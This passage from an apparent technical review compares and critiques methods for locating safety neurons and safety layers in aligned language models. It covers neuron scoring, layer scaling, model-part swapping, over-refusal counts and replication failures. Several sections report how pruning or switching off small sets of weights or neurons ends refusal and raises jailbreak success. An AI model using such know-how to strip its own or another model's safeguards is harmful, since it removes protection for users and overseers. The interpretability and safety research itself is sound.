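The approximation makes a single threshold hard to justify. A token's shares add up to one, so the change in them can't exceed $\sqrt2$ per token, but the change in the MLP's output has no such limit. The same $\epsilon$ could therefore be strict for query neurons and lenient for MLP neurons.

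The released code differs from the written definition. Li and colleagues use its settings, which select, for each request, the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons in each query, key and value matrix and the 2,000 highest-scoring in each up and down matrix. A neuron belongs to the region if it is selected for every request. Ranking within each matrix avoids comparing scores on different scales. It also removes the effect of a request's length, which raises all the scores together.

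However, a fixed number is stricter in some places than in others. In Llama-2-7B, 1,000 neurons are 24 percent of a query matrix's 4,096 outputs, and 2,000 are 18 percent of the 11,008 positions in an MLP. Llama-3-8B has only 1,024 outputs in each key and value matrix. If the code counts outputs there, as in the formula, nearly every key and value neuron is active for every request, and the intersection can exclude very few of them.

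Zhao and colleagues list as an advantage that their method does not impose a uniform quota, whereas the SNIP search of Wei and colleagues takes the same share of weights from every row. This is true of their written definition, but their code applies a quota to each matrix. The number of neurons that survive the intersection can still differ between matrices.

### Three requests and five neurons

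In the following invented example, the threshold is 1 and the scores that reach it are in bold. The last column shows the scores for a passage from an encyclopedia.

| Neuron | Fraud request | Drug request | Hacking request | Encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **2.4** | **2.1** | **2.6** | **2.5** |
| B | **1.3** | **1.2** | **1.5** | 0.2 |
| C | **3.8** | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D | **1.1** | **1.6** | 0.9 | 0.1 |
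| E | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | **1.4** |

The fraud request alone gives the region {A, B, C, D}. Adding the drug request removes C. Adding the hacking request removes D, which misses the threshold by 0.1, and leaves {A, B}. Further requests can remove neurons but not add them, because a neuron must meet the threshold on every request to stay in the region.

A rule that kept the two neurons with the highest average scores would instead select A and C, since C averages 1.5 and B averages 1.33, even though C responds only to fraud. With the intersection, a high score on one request is not enough to include a neuron in the region.

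Neuron A is in the region even though it responds just as strongly to the encyclopedia. Subtracting the neurons that are active for the encyclopedia, A and E, leaves only B. The result also depends on the cutoff. Taking the top three neurons for each text again leaves only B. With the top two, the intersection contains only A, which the subtraction removes, so the region is empty.

Zhao and colleagues measured how the set of safety neurons shrinks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct as requests are added. The search found 8,912 safety neurons with 10 requests, 4,825 with 50, 3,594 with 100 and 2,329 with 200. Going from 200 to 800 requests removed only 15 more, so they conclude that 200 are enough. The levelling-off is surprisingly sudden, since the second hundred requests removed 1,265 neurons and the next two hundred removed 7. A few unusual requests in the second hundred could explain this, because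 a single request can eliminate many neurons.

The stable count shows that about 2,300 neurons are active for nearly any request from this collection. These neurons may have nothing to do with harm, because neurons that are active for all text would also remain in the count, however many requests were used.

### Neurons that are active for any text

The definition above contains no benign requests, so it can't exclude such neurons, though some later papers describe the method as if it did. *SafeSeek* (2026), for example, describes the safety neurons of Zhao and colleagues as active for harmful requests and dormant for benign ones.

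There is good evidence that the condition matters. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) scored attention neurons by the same kind of change in output. They compared the top 3 percent for jailbreak requests, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals, with the top 3 percent for ordinary requests. The two sets overlapped by more than 90 percent. Their score is an average over requests, so the figure doesn't apply exactly to an intersection, but it suggests that most high-scoring neurons process requests in general. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) likewise expect that scoring rows of matrices with single prompts would pick out neurons that process prompts in general. They instead score the difference between matched harmful and benign prompts, to cancel out whatever the two have in common.

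Zhao and colleagues offer their own fix, but they introduce it for fine-tuning and don't include it in their definition of safety neurons. They run the same search on Wikipedia text, call the results *foundation neurons*, and exclude the safety neurons that are also foundation neurons. This subtraction produces a utility-isolated region. They use the remaining neurons in RSN-Tune, a training procedure meant to preserve refusal through later fine-tuning. It preserved refusal only in part, which they attribute to having too few safety neurons outside the overlap. If they are right, a substantial part of the original region was also active for Wikipedia text.

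Wikipedia is a questionable comparison, though, because its articles describe things rather than ask the model to do something. A neuron that responds to any instruction would be active for every harmful request but perhaps not for Wikipedia, in which case the subtraction would not remove it. Li and colleagues instead used 200 harmless instructions in the same format as the harmful ones, which should remove more of these neurons.

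However, subtraction may remove too much. The 2024 language study switched off neurons that mattered for other languages, including some that also scored high on English text, and English results on a mathematics test stayed the same. A neuron can evidently change a layer's output on every English text without being necessary for reasoning in English. This fits Zhao and colleagues' main evidence for specificity, which is that removing the unsubtracted set of safety neurons barely lowered general ability. Activity on all text is therefore a reason to doubt that a neuron is specific to safety, but it doesn't prove that the neuron is necessary for other tasks.

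### How the assumptions differ from those of SNIP and Wanda

SafeNeuron uses only the request, so it covers the stage at which a model could recognise harm but almost none of the stage at which the model writes its answer. Wei and colleagues' version of Wanda leaves out the first of these stages.

Because the score doesn't use a loss, it also isn't tied to the model's output. This is clearest in base models, which comply with nearly every harmful request. Zhao and colleagues search these models for safety neurons too, then train those neurons to make the model refuse. Since base models rarely refuse before this training, the search can't be finding neurons that already produce refusals. The neurons may be a good place to install refusal, but their scores before training only show that they take part in processing harmful requests.

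Because SafeNeuron doesn't use a loss, it is less likely to miss redundant neurons. It measures the change immediately after the neuron's own layer, where each of two redundant neurons still makes a difference. For the same reason, two neurons whose contributions cancel each other can both score high.

Unlike SNIP and Wanda, the intersection assumes that the same neurons serve every refusal. If refusals of drug and fraud requests depend on different groups of neurons, the intersection over a mixed dataset excludes both groups and leaves only the neurons common to both kinds of refusal. Those neurons could be a shared mechanism for refusing or could handle general language processing. SNIP and Wanda average over requests, so they can keep weights from both groups if the scores are high enough, and the regions they find may combine several mechanisms.

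### Safety neurons in different languages

Zhao and colleagues repeated the search with harmful requests in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese. They measured how much of one language's region also appears in another's:

$$\text{overlap}(x,y)=\frac{|N_x\cap N_y|}{|N_y|}$$

The overlap was usually below 30 percent. This measure gives higher values than intersection over union (IoU). For two regions of equal size, an overlap of 30 percent corresponds to an IoU of 0.18. The overlap also depends on the order of the languages. If an English region has 1,000 neurons, a Thai region has 200 and they share 150, the shared neurons make up 75 percent of the Thai region but only 15 percent of the English one.

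The result limits how serious the problem of general neurons can be. Neurons active for all text in all languages would be in all five regions, so they can usually make up at most 30 percent of any region. But neurons active for all Thai text would be in the Thai region and possibly in no other, and the 2024 study found such neurons by running almost the same search on plain text. The low overlap between languages may therefore come partly from ordinary language processing. Zhao and colleagues reply that safety neurons overlap much less between languages than language-specific neurons do, which suggests that language alone doesn't explain the low overlap.

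They infer that safety doesn't transfer from one language to another. Zhang and colleagues reach a different conclusion with a search that removes most language neurons. For each language, they subtract the top neurons for ordinary requests from the top neurons for jailbreak requests:

$$MS_\ell=S_\ell(D_{\text{jail}})\setminus S_\ell(D_{\text{norm}})$$

Both sets of requests are in language $\ell$, so neurons that respond to any Thai text, for example, drop out of the Thai region. The top 3 percent of attention neurons in the two conditions overlap by more than 90 percent, which leaves at most about 0.3 percent of attention neurons in the region. The neurons that a language shares with English are the intersection $MS_\ell\cap MS_{\text{English}}$. Although this shared group is small, suppressing it weakened refusal in the other languages as well.

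### Other ways to select safety neurons

Chen and colleagues compare two versions of a model instead of two kinds of request. One version has had only supervised fine-tuning, and the other has gone on to safety training. Both process the same prompts and responses, and the score of MLP neuron $i$ is the root mean square difference between its activations $a$ over all $T$ response tokens:

$$S_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(a^{\text{aligned}}_{it}-a^{\text{unaligned}}_{it}\right)^2}$$

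Chen and colleagues keep the 20,000 neurons with the highest scores, between 2.9 and 5.7 percent of the MLP neurons in their three models. A neuron that processes all text the same way before and after safety training scores zero, which addresses the main weakness of SafeNeuron. However, the method needs both versions of the model, and neuron $i$ has to represent the same thing in each. They ensured this by training the models themselves with a technique that only rescales activations. A neuron's activation can also change just because earlier layers send it different inputs, so a high score doesn't mean that safety training changed the neuron itself.

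Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tripwire*, a different group, treat the selection as a statistical problem. They record the activation of each row of the gate and up matrices at the last token of 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary instructions and 200 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A neuron has to pass three filters:

- Its average activation is higher for harmful requests than for ordinary instructions.
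- The difference is statistically significant in a Welch t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spread. A correction for testing so many neurons keeps the expected share of false selections at or below 5 percent.
- Its activation on the knowledge questions lies no more than halfway from its ordinary average to its harmful average. If those averages are 1 and 3, a neuron that averages 2.5 on the questions is out.

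The statistical test is easy to pass because, as *Tripwire* acknowledges, almost every neuron activates differently on harmful and ordinary requests. The final choice depends on a ranking by how often a random harmful request activates the neuron more strongly than a random ordinary one, and on selecting a fixed number of neurons, usually 1,000 or 2,500. The 5 percent limit covers only the error of selecting neurons whose activation doesn't really differ between the two collections. But the collections differ in topic and wording as well as in harm, so a neuron that responds to the vocabulary of chemistry could count as a correct selection.

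The filters replace an approach that trains a classifier on each layer to tell harmful requests from benign ones, then keeps the neurons to which the classifier gives large weights. *Tripwire* objects that a layer has far more neurons than there are requests to learn from, so many different sets of weights fit the data equally well and a large weight may mean little. Tian et al. (2026) still used such classifiers in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* to select neurons in five code-writing models.

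*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) keeps more of the original idea. It starts from the term that an MLP neuron adds to the running vector, $u_k\,W_{\text{down}}[:,k]$, whose length is the SafeNeuron score for a single token, but counts only the part that lies along a refusal direction, a direction in the running vector associated with refusing. A neuron that adds a large vector unrelated to refusal scores near zero, and one whose vector points against that direction gets a negative score. The score keeps the sign that SafeNeuron discards, but the selection now depends on how well the refusal direction captures refusal.

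## Locating a block of safety layers

The safety-layer method looks for one block of consecutive layers, so it only has to find where the block starts and ends. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* does this in two stages. The first compares the model's internal vectors for harmful and harmless requests, which gives a rough range. The second multiplies the weights in that range by a constant and adjusts the edges according to how often the model refuses. Zongmin Li and colleagues, who compared the four search methods, repeated both stages and got the same result in the first but not in the second.

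### Stage one: where two curves part

A chat model wraps every request in a fixed template, so the last token before the answer is always the same. Its vector starts out identical for all requests, and differences can enter only through self-attention to earlier tokens. At the last layer, this vector determines the first word of the answer, so it is a sensible place to look for the point where the model begins to treat harmful requests differently.

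Shen Li and co-authors ran 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions through four aligned models and recorded this vector at every layer. They then drew random pairs of questions and computed the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The method averages the similarities at each layer separately for pairs of harmless questions and for mixed pairs, with one harmless and one harmful question. This gives two curves across the layers. The method then measures the gap between them by converting the similarities to angles and subtracting. If harmless pairs have a similarity of 0.9 at some layer and mixed pairs 0.8, the angles are about 26 and 37 degrees, and the gap is about 11 degrees.

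In all four models, the two curves stay close together through the first few layers, separate quickly, and then remain a roughly constant distance apart. The layers where the gap widens are the first estimate of the safety layers. Shen Li and co-authors interpret the three parts of the plot as a preliminary reading of the sentence, the detection of malicious intent, and the analysis of meaning. This order is odd, because a model can hardly detect malicious intent before working out what the sentence means.

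Shen Li and co-authors repeated the comparison on the unaligned base versions of three of the models (Microsoft never released one for Phi-3) and did not find the same pattern. They conclude that safety training creates the gap. Their result is the best evidence against another explanation, that the curves separate only because harmful questions differ from harmless ones in topic.

Li and colleagues repeated stage one with the original harmful questions and with nine new sets from PKU-SafeRLHF-QA, a public collection of questions and answers labelled for harm. All ten sets produced the same three-part pattern, and the gap began to widen and levelled off at about the same layers as in the original paper. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) also found a gap that widens steeply from the middle layers onwards in every aligned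 model it examined.

This is good evidence that the pattern is real, but the ten datasets are a weaker test than they sound because nine came from one source and the harmless questions stayed the same throughout. Li and colleagues also judged the match by looking at the plots, which can show that the gap opens in roughly the same place but not whether the block begins at layer 6 or layer 8.

### What the gap leaves out

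The over-refusal paper infers from the early layers, where the curves run together, that these layers cannot identify malicious content. The measurement doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Suppose we scale all the vectors to length 1, and let $\mu_U$ and $\mu_H$ be the average vectors for harmless and harmful questions at some layer. For questions drawn independently, the average similarity is $\mu_U\cdot\mu_U$ for harmless pairs and $\mu_U\cdot\mu_H$ for mixed pairs, so the difference between the curves is

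$$\mu_U\cdot(\mu_U-\mu_H)$$

The gap between the curves is zero whenever the two averages differ only in a direction perpendicular to $\mu_U$. For example, if $\mu_U=(0.9,\,0)$ and $\mu_H=(0.9,\,0.4)$, both curves are at 0.81, although the second coordinate may separate harmful from harmless questions perfectly. A layer can therefore carry information about harm before the curves diverge.

Pairs of two harmful questions would fill this blind spot. Their average similarity is $\mu_H\cdot\mu_H$, here 0.97, and the squared distance between the two averages is

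$$\lVert\mu_U-\mu_H\rVert^2=\mu_U\cdot\mu_U+\mu_H\cdot\mu_H-2\,\mu_U\cdot\mu_H$$

which gives 0.81 + 0.97 − 1.62 = 0.16, the square of the missing 0.4. Shen Li and co-authors did compute similarities for harmful pairs, but they measure the gap from the other two curves.

### Stage two: moving the edges

The second stage uses over-refusal, the tendency of aligned models to refuse harmless requests that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Shen Li and co-authors collected 731 such requests. An aligned model already refuses nearly all openly harmful requests, so strengthening its safety layers could hardly increase those refusals. With borderline requests, the number of refusals can either rise or fall.

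The search multiplies every weight in a candidate block by a factor $\alpha$ and counts how many of the 731 requests the model then refuses. It starts from the range found in stage one and extends the block by one layer at a time. With $\alpha$ above 1, adding a layer that matters for safety should raise the count. Adding a layer that doesn't should lower it, according to Shen Li and co-authors, because the safety weights then make up a smaller share of what has been amplified. If $R(i,j)$ is the number of refusals when layers $i$ to $j$ are scaled, the upper edge is

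$$j^*=\arg\max_j R(i,j)\ \text{ for }\alpha>1,\qquad j^*=\arg\min_j R(i,j)\ \text{ for }\alpha<1$$

The same procedure then adjusts the lower edge. In this invented example, $\alpha$ is above 1 and the starting range is layers 6 to 10:

| Scaled layers | Refusals out of 731 |
|---|---|
| 6–10 | 240 |
| 6–11 | 262 |
| 6–12 | 281 |
| 6–13 | 270 |
| 6–14 | 251 |

The number of refusals peaks at layer 12, which becomes the upper edge. If layers 5–12 then give 274 refusals and layers 7–12 give 266, the lower edge stays at 6.

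*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* reports these ranges:

| Model | Safety layers | Number of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 7 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 6–14 | 9 |
| gemma-2b-it | 6–11 | 6 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 11–15 | 5 |

The paper goes on to freeze these layers during fine-tuning, in order to preserve refusal.

Scaling a layer's weights by $\alpha$ shrinks its output by more than that factor. For Phi-3, where $\alpha$ was 0.8, scaling all three MLP matrices multiplies the MLP's output by roughly $\alpha^3$, or 0.51, because their effects compound. In self-attention, scaling the value and output matrices multiplies the result by $\alpha^2$, or 0.64, and the smaller queries and keys make the model spread its attention more evenly over the tokens. The model's other abilities also use these layers, so scaling each additional layer is likely to do some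 general damage.

That damage could also explain a peak. Scaling up a few layers might make the model more cautious, while scaling up many might leave it unable to write a clear refusal. The count would then rise and fall even if the added layers were no less relevant to safety than the ones before them. Measuring general ability at each step would help distinguish the two explanations.

### What the method assumes

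Stage two assumes that the safety layers are contiguous and can't test this, because it always returns a single block. Suppose layers 7 to 9 and 20 to 22 both mattered for refusal and the layers between them didn't. The count would rise up to layer 9, fall, and rise again up to layer 22. Choosing the second peak would add ten irrelevant layers, while choosing the first would miss half of the relevant ones. Layers inside a block can also matter to different degrees, as *Localizing Safety Alignment* found by copying aligned parts into base models. The block may therefore only roughly locate the weights that refusal depends on.

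Stage one also assumes that a model that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones will refuse the harmful ones. But the two curves would still diverge if the model recognised a request as fraud and helped anyway. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) shows that vectors can separate many layers before the model's internal state predicts a refusal. It compared three forms of the same prompts in a model with at least 60 layers and found that their vectors were already separable at layer 1. For each layer, it also looked for a direction that distinguishes prompts the model refuses from prompts it answers. The probability that a refused prompt scored higher along that direction than an answered one first passed 0.95 at layer 31, and exceeded 0.99 at layers 50 to 55. The three forms differed in wording rather than in harm, so these layer numbers don't carry over to stage one.

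Stage two avoids this problem by counting actual refusals, but it counts refusals of harmless requests. It assumes that over-refusal rises and falls with safety, which is plausible if a single mechanism refuses both harmful and harmless requests and reacts too easily to words like "kill". But in the plots in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), harmful and over-refused requests are distinguishable at some intermediate layers and overlap more and more in later ones. Some layers therefore seem to represent the difference between a dangerous request and one that only sounds dangerous, and later layers seem to lose it. If over-refusal arises partly in those later layers, scaling them could change the number of over-refusals without changing how the model handles harmful requests. The most direct check would be to scale the final block down and see whether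 the model starts answering harmful requests.

### Repeating stage two

The published code for the safety-layer method doesn't include the part that identifies refusals, and the paper explains only that each aligned model opens its refusals with a few fixed phrases. Li and colleagues therefore had to build their own refusal counters, and they tried two. The first searched the answers for phrases such as "I cannot", using a separate list for each model. Each list combined the patterns in the original paper with others they had noticed. The second gave the request and the start of the answer to GPT-4 Turbo, which classified the answer as a refusal, as following the instruction, or as unclear.

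To check both counters, one of the replication's authors classified each model's answers to 100 of the requests by hand. Cohen's kappa measures how well two judges agree beyond chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. If two judges agree on 95 percent of answers and would agree on 60 percent by chance, kappa is (0.95 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or about 0.88.

| Model | Keywords and human | GPT-4 and human |
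|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| gemma | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Phi-3 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

GPT-4 agreed closely with the human on every model, and more closely than keyword matching did. Keyword matching did worst on gemma, probably because a helpful answer can contain a phrase like "not able" and a refusal can avoid every phrase on the list. However, all these answers came from unscaled models. The search has to classify answers from models whose weights have been multiplied by a constant, and those answers may be harder to judge.

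Neither counter reproduced the published results on the original 731 requests. For Llama 2, both refusal counts differed from the published number even before any scaling. For Llama 3, the counts during the search for the upper edge differed in magnitude from the published ones. For Phi-3, $\alpha$ is below 1 and the edge should be where the count is lowest. The count seemed to reach its minimum only at the model's last layer, far from the published edge at layer 15. Damage that accumulates with each weakened layer would produce such a curve, but Li and colleagues don't test this explanation.

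The mismatch on the unscaled Llama 2 is the most informative of these because no layer has been altered. The two groups must have differed in how they recognised refusals or how they generated the answers, for instance in the prompt template or the sampling settings. The new counter's agreement with GPT-4 on this model (a kappa of 0.98) makes a large error in the new counter unlikely, but it isn't evidence of how the original counter behaved.

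Li and colleagues then tested whether different requests would at least give the same edge when GPT-4 did the counting. They built two more datasets of the same size by sampling equally from the ten categories of OR-Bench, a public benchmark of 80,000 harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. They kept the lower edge at the starting point from stage one of the original paper and searched only for the upper edge.

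On Llama 2, both new datasets produced curves with several peaks. Li and colleagues list peaks at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29, all beyond the published edge at 14. For Llama 3, they list peaks at layers 13, 16 and 28, while the published edge is at 12. On gemma, the curve for the original requests was too smooth to mark an edge. On Phi-3, neither new dataset gave a minimum. Li and colleagues therefore report no intersection over union (IoU) for the safety-layer method and record it as unable to identify a region.

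The disagreement is large even for a unit as coarse as a layer. If two searches on Llama 3 returned layers 6 to 13 and layers 6 to 28, the blocks would share 8 of 23 layers, an IoU of 0.35. The larger block would cover most of the model.

Li and colleagues count the multiple peaks as evidence against contiguous safety layers. Two separate groups of layers would produce multiple peaks, but so could chance. If adding a layer changes the verdict on 40 of 731 requests, and each change is equally likely to go either way, the total typically moves by about 6, so a small second peak could be due to chance. The bands in the replication's plots show only how many answers GPT-4 labeled unclear, so they don't show whether the peaks are larger than this. Chance is a less convincing explanation for edges as far apart as 13 and 28, unless the curve between them is nearly flat, in which case the peak isn't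 a reliable way to choose an edge.

The original ranges could still be correct for the original requests and way of counting, but checking this would require the missing code. Li and colleagues never moved the lower edges, so those remain untested. The gap between the curves appeared with every dataset, so the replication doesn't count against it. A developer who wants to freeze the safety layers can find a rough middle range by repeating stage one, but has no reproducible way to decide exactly where the block should end.

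## How large the regions are and where in the model they lie

Published estimates of a safety region's size run from 0.1 percent of a model's parameters to more than a quarter of its layers. They differ partly because some papers count weights, others neurons and others layers. Converting the figures to weights in one model, Llama-2-7B, makes them comparable.

### Converting the sizes to weights

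Each layer of Llama-2-7B has four self-attention matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and three MLP matrices of 4,096 by 11,008:

$$4\cdot 4096^2+3\cdot 4096\cdot 11008\approx 67.1\text{ million}+135.3\text{ million}=202.4\text{ million}$$

The 32 layers have 6.48 billion weights in total, so each layer has 3.1 percent of them. SafeNeuron defines a neuron as a single row or column, which has 4,096 weights, so about 15,800 such neurons make up 1 percent of the total. Chen's neurons are three times as large because each spans all three MLP matrices.

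| Source | Reported size | Share of what | Weights in Llama-2-7B | Share of layer weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | about 3% | weights, after subtraction | 194 million | 3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | under 1% | parameters | under 65 million | under 1% |
| Zhao and colleagues | about 0.5% | parameters | 32 million | 0.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | about 0.5% | neurons | 22 million | 0.35% |
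| Zhao and colleagues | 0.1% | parameters | 6 million | 0.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | about 5% (5.7% in Llama 2) | MLP neurons | 246 million | 3.8% |
| Shen Li and co-authors | 9 of 32 layers | layers | 1.8 billion | 28% |

The region that Wei and colleagues found is scattered over the whole model but contains about as many weights as a single layer. Zhao and colleagues write that the layer-based search and Chen's search each attribute nearly 10 percent of parameters to safety, but neither search's figure is close to that when converted to a share of parameters.

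The four figures from Zhao and colleagues come from different parts of one paper, which switches between shares of neurons and shares of parameters. This helps explain part of the spread. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the 2,329 safety neurons they found are about 0.21 percent of the neurons that the method scores, but their 9.5 million weights are 0.12 percent of the model's 8 billion parameters, which fits the lowest figure.

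Even after conversion, regions of the same size can have different effects. Zeroing 4,096 weights that form one row of a matrix sets one output to zero, while zeroing 4,096 weights scattered over the whole matrix removes about one from each row and hardly changes any output. A region made of whole neurons can therefore do as much damage when removed as a larger region made of single weights.

### Which sizes are measured and which are chosen

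The 3 percent figure is partly a choice by Wei and colleagues, who limited their main comparison to regions below 3 percent of the weights. The apparent size of the region also depends on the test. Removing 0.63 percent of the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat raised the attack success rate (ASR) to only 10 percent on direct requests, but to 97 percent on requests with an adversarial suffix, a string of text optimised to get past refusals. Removing 2.41 percent raised the ASR on direct requests to 92 percent. The 13-billion-parameter model needed a smaller share, 1.72 percent for an ASR of 96 percent, though this was more weights in total.

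In their replication, Zongmin Li and colleagues report the overlap between datasets separately for each setting of the safety and utility cutoffs, $q$ and $p$, rather than for a single region size.

Subtracting the top utility weights from the top safety weights shows how much the two sets overlap. With both cutoffs at 5 percent, 2.41 percent of the weights remain, so more than half of the top safety weights are also top utility weights. If the two rankings were unrelated, the subtraction would remove only 5 percent of the top safety weights.

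The size of SafeNeuron's region also depends on a setting. For each request, the released code selects a quota of 1,000 neurons per attention matrix and 2,000 per MLP matrix. In Llama-2-7B, the selected neurons contain 917 million weights, or 14 percent of all the weights in the layers. That is the upper limit on the region, which shrinks because SafeNeuron keeps only the neurons selected for every request. If each request selected neurons at random, on average fewer than one neuron in the whole model would remain after ten requests. Thousands remain after 200, so the model must process the requests in a consistent way. But the exact number has no special meaning, because a larger quota would have let more neurons through.

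To choose their 20,000 neurons, Chen and colleagues copied activations from the safety-trained model into the version without safety training, adding neurons in order of their scores until this restored about 90 percent of the safety gain. They used the same number for all three models, so the share of MLP neurons falls from 5.7 percent in Llama 2 to 2.9 percent in Gemma, which has almost twice as many. A stricter rule would have given a much smaller region. In Llama 2, only 876 neurons changed their activation by more than 0.1.

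The most informative size is probably the smallest number of units whose removal ends refusal. Zhao and colleagues report that they ended refusal by removing 0.2 percent of neurons in Mistral-7B-Instruct, 0.4 percent in Llama-2-7B-chat and 0.5 percent in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These figures are upper limits, since a better ranking of neurons might make it possible to end refusal by removing fewer.

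### Attention or MLP

In Llama-2-7B-chat, Zhao and colleagues find 77 percent of the safety neurons in self-attention and 23 percent in the MLP. They consider this plausible because attention is mainly for understanding text and the MLP mainly for supplying knowledge, and recognising a threat depends more on understanding. The 77 percent also exceeds attention's share of the rows and columns that the method scores, which is 36 percent, or 53 percent if the up row and down column of one MLP position count as a single neuron.

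However, the comparison depends on the scores, which measure the size of a vector for an MLP neuron but a change in attention shares for a query or key neuron. Llama models rescale the running vector to a standard size before each attention part, each MLP and the final output. Doubling the token embeddings, the attention output matrices and the down projections would therefore double the running vector without changing the model's answers, apart from a negligible effect of a small stabilising constant. But it would also double the score of every MLP neuron, while the query and key scores would stay the same. With a single threshold, more MLP neurons would then enter the region and attention's share of it would fall.

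The released code avoids this problem by ranking neurons within each matrix, but its quotas admit a larger share of the attention neurons than of the MLP neurons. A longer list gives a neuron near the cutoff a better chance of being selected every time. If the 77 percent figure comes from this code, attention neurons passed the intersection two to five times as often as MLP neurons, and the quotas could account for some of that difference.

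SNIP and Wanda can't show whether the refusal parameters are concentrated in the MLP, because they take the same share of weights from every row. In Llama-2-7B, the MLP has 67 percent of the weights, so before subtraction it also has 67 percent of any SNIP or Wanda region.

Wei and colleagues do report a difference between the two parts, but it concerns overlap. For each matrix in Llama-2-7B-chat they took the top 5 percent of weights for safety and the top 5 percent for utility, both by SNIP score, and computed their Jaccard index (IoU). The index was lower in MLP matrices than in attention matrices. Their region sizes imply an average of about 0.35 over the whole model:

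$$J=\frac{5-2.41}{5+2.41}\approx 0.35$$

Unrelated rankings would give about 0.03. Wei and colleagues found the same contrast with ActSVD, where the main directions for safety and utility were less alike in the MLP.

A lower index means that safety and utility are easier to separate in the MLP, not that safety is located there. Suppose the top 5 percent of weights for safety are selected in each matrix, and 60 percent of those in an attention matrix are also top utility weights, against 40 percent in an MLP matrix. Removing the shared weights leaves 2 percent of the attention matrix and 3 percent of the MLP matrix in the region, even though the attention weights may matter just as much for refusal. *Localizing Safety Alignment* treats this result as agreeing with its own evidence for the MLP, but the agreement is weaker than it looks.

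### Swapping parts between matched models

*Localizing Safety Alignment*, published in August 2026, copies parts of an aligned model into an unaligned one, rather than removing them, and counts how many refusals appear. This requires pairs of models with the same architecture. One pair is RealSafe-R1-7B, trained on about 15,000 safety examples, and the DeepSeek reasoning model it was built from. Both use the Qwen architecture and have 28 layers. The other pair is a safety-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and its unaligned counterpart, both with 32 layers.

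The researchers took test prompts from three public collections of harmful requests, keeping up to 30 from each that the aligned model refuses and the unaligned one answers. A hybrid model's score therefore measures how much of this difference comes from the copied weights. The researchers read all the answers themselves. For the Qwen pair, they repeated the main experiments with 100 new prompts.

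| Weights copied | TwinPrompt (of 30) | SGXSTest (of 30) | AdvBench (of 30) | Larger set (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen pair, all attention | 5 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Qwen pair, all MLP | 19 | 17 | 27 | 61 |
| Llama pair, all attention | 5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Llama pair, all MLP | 21 | 4 | 17 | – |

The MLP weights transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights in every comparison. They also transferred more wrongful refusals. In the larger test, the hybrid with aligned MLPs refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts that the aligned model had wrongly refused and the unaligned one had answered, while the hybrid with aligned attention refused 2 of them.

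However, the MLP is also larger than attention, with about seven times as many weights in the Qwen architecture and about four times as many in Llama 3.1. The ratio of refusals in the larger test, 61 to 8, is close to Qwen's ratio of weights. This comparison is rough, because refusals needn't grow in proportion to the number of weights copied, but it makes the Qwen results weak evidence that refusal is concentrated in the MLP. The Llama results are better evidence, because copying all the attention weights produced no refusals on two of the three collections.

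To find which layers matter most, the study divides the MLPs into blocks of four layers. A greedy search starts from the unaligned model and repeatedly adds the aligned block that most increases the number of refusals, until all the blocks are in. All six searches, one for each combination of two pairs and three collections, added layers 8 to 11 first (counting from 0).

The margins were small. In the Qwen pair, this block produced 7 refusals on TwinPrompt against 6 for the next best block, and 10 against 9 on AdvBench. On SGXSTest it tied with four other blocks at 3. In the Llama pair it produced 2 refusals against 1 on TwinPrompt and 1 against 0 on AdvBench, and no block produced any on SGXSTest. The search broke both ties by counting answers that were safe without being refusals. In the larger test, layers 8 to 11 led with 13 refusals out of 100, followed by layers 20 to 23 with 11. The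 same block kept coming first, which is some evidence for it, but the six searches share two pairs of models, and a few different answers could have changed several of the first choices.

The later steps of the search suggest that refusal is spread widely. In the larger test, the number of refusals rose from 13 with one block to 29, 42, 52, 54 and 64 as the search added more, then fell to 61 with the last. The best single block therefore accounts for about a fifth of the refusals that all the MLPs transfer together. The three blocks added after it covered layers 16 to 27, all in the second half of the model.

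When half of the layers were copied at a time, attention included, the half that transferred more refusals differed between the two pairs. In the Qwen pair, the second half transferred 44 refusals out of 100 and the first half 24. In the Llama pair, the first half transferred 18, 2 and 10 refusals on the three collections, and the second half 0, 2 and 0.

### Early, middle or late layers

Zhao and colleagues tested the role of depth by switching off safety neurons layer by layer, starting from the first. Refusal had almost completely broken down by the tenth layer in two models and the sixteenth in another. When they started from the last layer instead, refusal broke down only after they had switched off nearly all the safety neurons. This suggests that the early safety neurons are necessary, but damage to an early layer also affects every later layer. A control that switched off equally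 many random neurons in the same early layers would show how much of the effect is specific to safety neurons.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, removed whole layers. For each harmful prompt, they removed longer and longer sequences of consecutive layers until the model gave a harmful answer, then counted which layers appeared most often in the sequences whose removal produced one. They never removed layer 0, and they removed at most half of the model.

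Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, looked for the single layer that affects refusal most. They multiplied the weights of one layer $l$ by $1+\alpha$ and by $1-\alpha$, and counted the refusals, $c_l^+$ and $c_l^-$, on harmless requests that sound harmful:

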